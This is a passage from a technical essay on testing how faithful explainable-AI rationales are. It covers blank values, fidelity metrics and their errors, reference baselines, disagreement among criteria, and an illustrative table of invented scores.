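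The "black" value was far outside the range of the scans. All the scores in that column are close to one third, which is what the average over the three classes would be if the classifier gave the same output for every damaged scan. The first few black patches may therefore have made the output nearly constant, whichever patches they were.

Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking, which requires access to the model. Filling patches with the scan's own minimum intensity doesn't need that access, and it separates Grad-CAM from random removal almost as well, by 0.153. The classifier was right on only 57% of 116 test scans, so these figures may not hold for other models, but trying a second blank value takes little work.

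### Labels or probabilities

Because label agreement ignores confidence, it usually allows shorter rationales than probability agreement does. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) measures the difference for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before they answer. Preserving the answer required keeping 54% of the reasoning, while preserving the probabilities as well required 61% or 66%, depending on the tolerance.

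When the black box is very confident, a large change in the odds can look small as a change in probability. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is less than one percentage point, but the odds of "positive" shrink by a factor of about ten. A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 looks much larger, but the odds shrink by only a third. Log-odds show this difference, so it makes sense to report them too for confident models.

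The result also depends on how scores are averaged. Suppose the black box gives two reviews a probability of 0.80 each, and gives their rationales alone 0.60 and 1.00. Average sufficiency is zero because the gain cancels the loss. Average drop, which Madabushi and colleagues include among their baselines, counts gains as zero and divides losses by the original probability, so it is 12.5% for the same two reviews.

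#### A warning about confident models

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, warn that fidelity scores become uninformative when a model is very confident. They trained several classifiers on malnutrition data from Madagascar, explained them with SHAP and LIME, and replaced the k most important features with their averages. Their fidelity score is

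$$F_k(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus F_k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}$$

where $x_{\setminus F_k}$ is the input after the replacement and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

They interpret a score near 1 as a sign that removing the features noticeably shifts the prediction, but the formula implies that a high score means the prediction hardly depends on those features. If the output stays at 0.9 after the features are removed, the score is 1, and if it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.33.

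This error affects their conclusions. For the neural network, replacing LIME's top three features changed the output by only 1.6% on average, while replacing SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1%. Yet they take LIME's score of 0.984 as evidence that its top three features are important.

The Trust Score averages fidelity and robustness, which is how stable the explanation is when the input changes slightly. LIME scores higher than SHAP for this network, 0.812 to 0.729. If the fidelity part were reversed, SHAP would be ahead, 0.47 to 0.43.

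The warning also needs correcting. Ralinirina and colleagues first predict that fidelity will approach 1 for very confident models, because removing even important features barely changes the output. But their most striking case, an XGBoost classifier, scores 0.620 with SHAP whether they replace 3 of the 83 features or 82, so the output changes by 38% on average. They later say the curve is flat because a confident model's output shifts by a roughly constant fraction whichever features are missing.

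Another possibility is that the classifier relies on one or two features, which both explainers rank among the top three. Replacing those would cause the whole change, and further replacements would add nothing, so the flat curve would be a success for the explainers. Replacing three random features would help to decide between these possibilities. If the score is again 0.620, the test doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. If it is close to 1, the explainers probably found the important features. The study doesn't report this comparison. With 253 records, 30 of them in the audit, it is also too small to support a general rule about confident models.

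### Reference points and repeated runs

A score needs at least three reference points:

- A constant prediction matches the black box as often as its most common output occurs. If a fraud detector calls 95% of payments legitimate, a score of 95% requires no explanation at all.
- Randomly chosen chunks at the same k show how much any selection of that size reveals. For a keep test with a second network, the fairest version trains a new network on random selections. VIBI's own approximator has mostly practiced on its explainer's choices and might do badly on others.
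- The full input shows how well the evaluating model can do when nothing is missing. The black box always agrees with itself, but a second network trained on full inputs may not copy it perfectly.

With the second and third reference points, we can calculate how much of the available gain the explainer achieves:

$$\frac{s-s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{random}}}$$

VIBI's rationale fidelity is 77.5% with four patches. If a network with the full image scored 98% and random patches scored 30%, VIBI would achieve 70% of the possible gain over random patches. If random patches scored 60% instead, it would achieve only 46%. Without the random score, we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

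Each comparison also needs several training runs, with all results reported, not just the best. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of five points, five runs per method leave a standard error of 3.2 points on the difference between two averages. A four-point lead would then be weak evidence that one method is better. Fixing the random seed, as Sakib and colleagues do, makes a result reproducible but doesn't show how much another seed would change it.

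Finally, a single k can favor one method by accident, so the score should be a curve over k. Hase and colleagues average sufficiency and comprehensiveness over several rationale lengths, which is better than using one length but can still hide differences. In the breast MRI study, for example, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tie at 0.336 over the whole deletion curve. Over the first 30% of removal steps, Gradient Attention Rollout is ahead, with 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117, although the confidence intervals overlap. This early part is more relevant to someone who wants a short rationale.

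One way to produce such a curve is to rank the chunks once and cut the list at different lengths, so that each longer rationale contains the shorter ones. A dip then suggests that the added chunk was evidence against the output or that the evaluating model handled the new combination badly. The other way is to retrain for each k, which also introduces variation between runs and probably affected L2X's result at six patches.

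### When valid tests disagree

The tests can disagree even with good settings. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such disagreement is to be expected. A list of five words could mean that the words are enough to produce the output or that the output depends on them, so it can be faithful in one sense and not in the other.

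Eight existing measures can be described in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favorable response from the model, and how to combine the results. One group of measures checks whether numerical attributions predict changes in the model's output, a second checks whether altering the selected features changes the output, and a third checks whether the selected features are enough to support it.

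Measures from different groups can provably reverse each other's rankings. In one example, a model has four yes/no features and outputs 20 on the input in question. Three explanations assign different importance values to the features, and each explanation's top two features form its rationale. Infidelity is the average squared error when the values are used to predict how the output changes if a single feature is switched off.

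| Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores better on one test. The first gives the correct value for every feature, but keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves an output of 1 out of 20. Features 3 and 4 have the smallest individual effects, yet removing both lowers the output by 19. No input is off-distribution and no result is due to chance, so better measurement wouldn't remove the disagreement.

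Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of test. Their case study concerns US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with a form of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, which serves as the blank value. Shanklin and colleagues favor a profile close to the approval threshold, because the lender has to explain why it refused the application instead of approving it. The bank's researchers allow such a profile but use a more favorable one in their illustration.

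How to treat joint effects is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use add 4 points of risk (in log-odds) only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would help the applicant more, because it would remove all 4 points. Measuring each factor's individual effect fails in the opposite case, where either of two problems triggers the same penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, just as removing "superb" leaves "moving".

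This argument explains why sufficiency and comprehensiveness can both be legitimate, but it doesn't justify every disagreement. The black patches in the breast MRI study made good and random rankings look alike, and it is hard to think of a purpose that would justify using them. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of blank value can either reflect a test's purpose or introduce error. Their framework covers only tests that query the model being explained, which excludes VIBI's two scores.

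### A worked diagnosis

The scores in the next table are invented. An explainer selects four of 49 patches for each digit, and five tests score the same rationales by the percentage of matching labels. Each row after the first shows a possible set of results. The random-mask evaluator was trained on the black box's outputs using masks as sparse as the rationales. A constant prediction scores 11%, a network trained on full images scores 98%, and repeated runs usually differ by less than three points.

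| Result | Approximator on t\* | Approximator on t | New network trained on t | Random-mask evaluator on t | Black box on t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: random patches | 90 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 25 |
| High on all tests | 96 | 94 | 95 | 93 | 92 |
| Low only for the approximator on t | 95 | 60 | 94 | 92 | 90 |
| High only on t\* | 95 | 52 | 57 | 55 | 27 |
| Low for the random-mask evaluator and the black box | 95 | 93 | 96 | 56 | 28 |
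| Low only for the black box | 95 | 93 | 95 | 92 | 35 |
| High only for the black box | 62 | 55 | 58 | 56 | 93 |

If all scores are high, the four patches are probably enough to predict the output. The scores can't show whether the black box used these patches in the intact image, because other patches might have predicted the output equally well. They also can't rule out that the explainer left out strong evidence for another digit. If removing the patches changes the output, that is evidence that the black box used them.

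When only the approximator's score on t is low, the masked images do contain the needed information, since a new network recovers the output from them. The problem is the approximator's training. It may never have learned to handle full-strength patches or these combinations of patches, or the training run may have failed. Repeating the training and then continuing it briefly on hard masks would help to find the cause.

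A score that is high only on t\* suggests a leak, because on hard masks the rationales do no better than random patches. The leak could come from faint traces of the unselected patches or from the 12 different selections. Setting each mask's unselected patches to zero removes the first source, and scoring each relaxed mask separately removes the second.

Encoding is the most likely explanation when the approximator and the new network do well but the random-mask evaluator and the black box do not. Alternatively, the evaluator may have seen too few selections like these in training, while the blanks disrupted the black box. Training a network on the masks alone, without any pixels, can test for encoding. If it predicts the output about 95% of the time, the positions reveal the answer, but if it does no better than a constant prediction, they don't. A score in between is ambiguous, because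 a sensible choice of patches also varies with the digit.

If only the black box scores low, the patches are informative, but the black box may normally rely on other patches, or the blanks may disturb it. A large improvement with a different blank value would suggest that the blanks are the problem. If the score stays low with several blank values, it becomes more likely that the black box relies on other patches.

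In the last row, the black box correctly predicts its original output from the masked image t 93% of the time. A new network could in principle do at least as well, so its 58% reflects a failure of training. The random-mask evaluator's 56% may have another cause. If the explainer searched for patches that make the black box return the desired label on a blank background, those patches may not be evidence for that label in ordinary images. The table can't show whether they also influenced the black box when it processed the whole digit.
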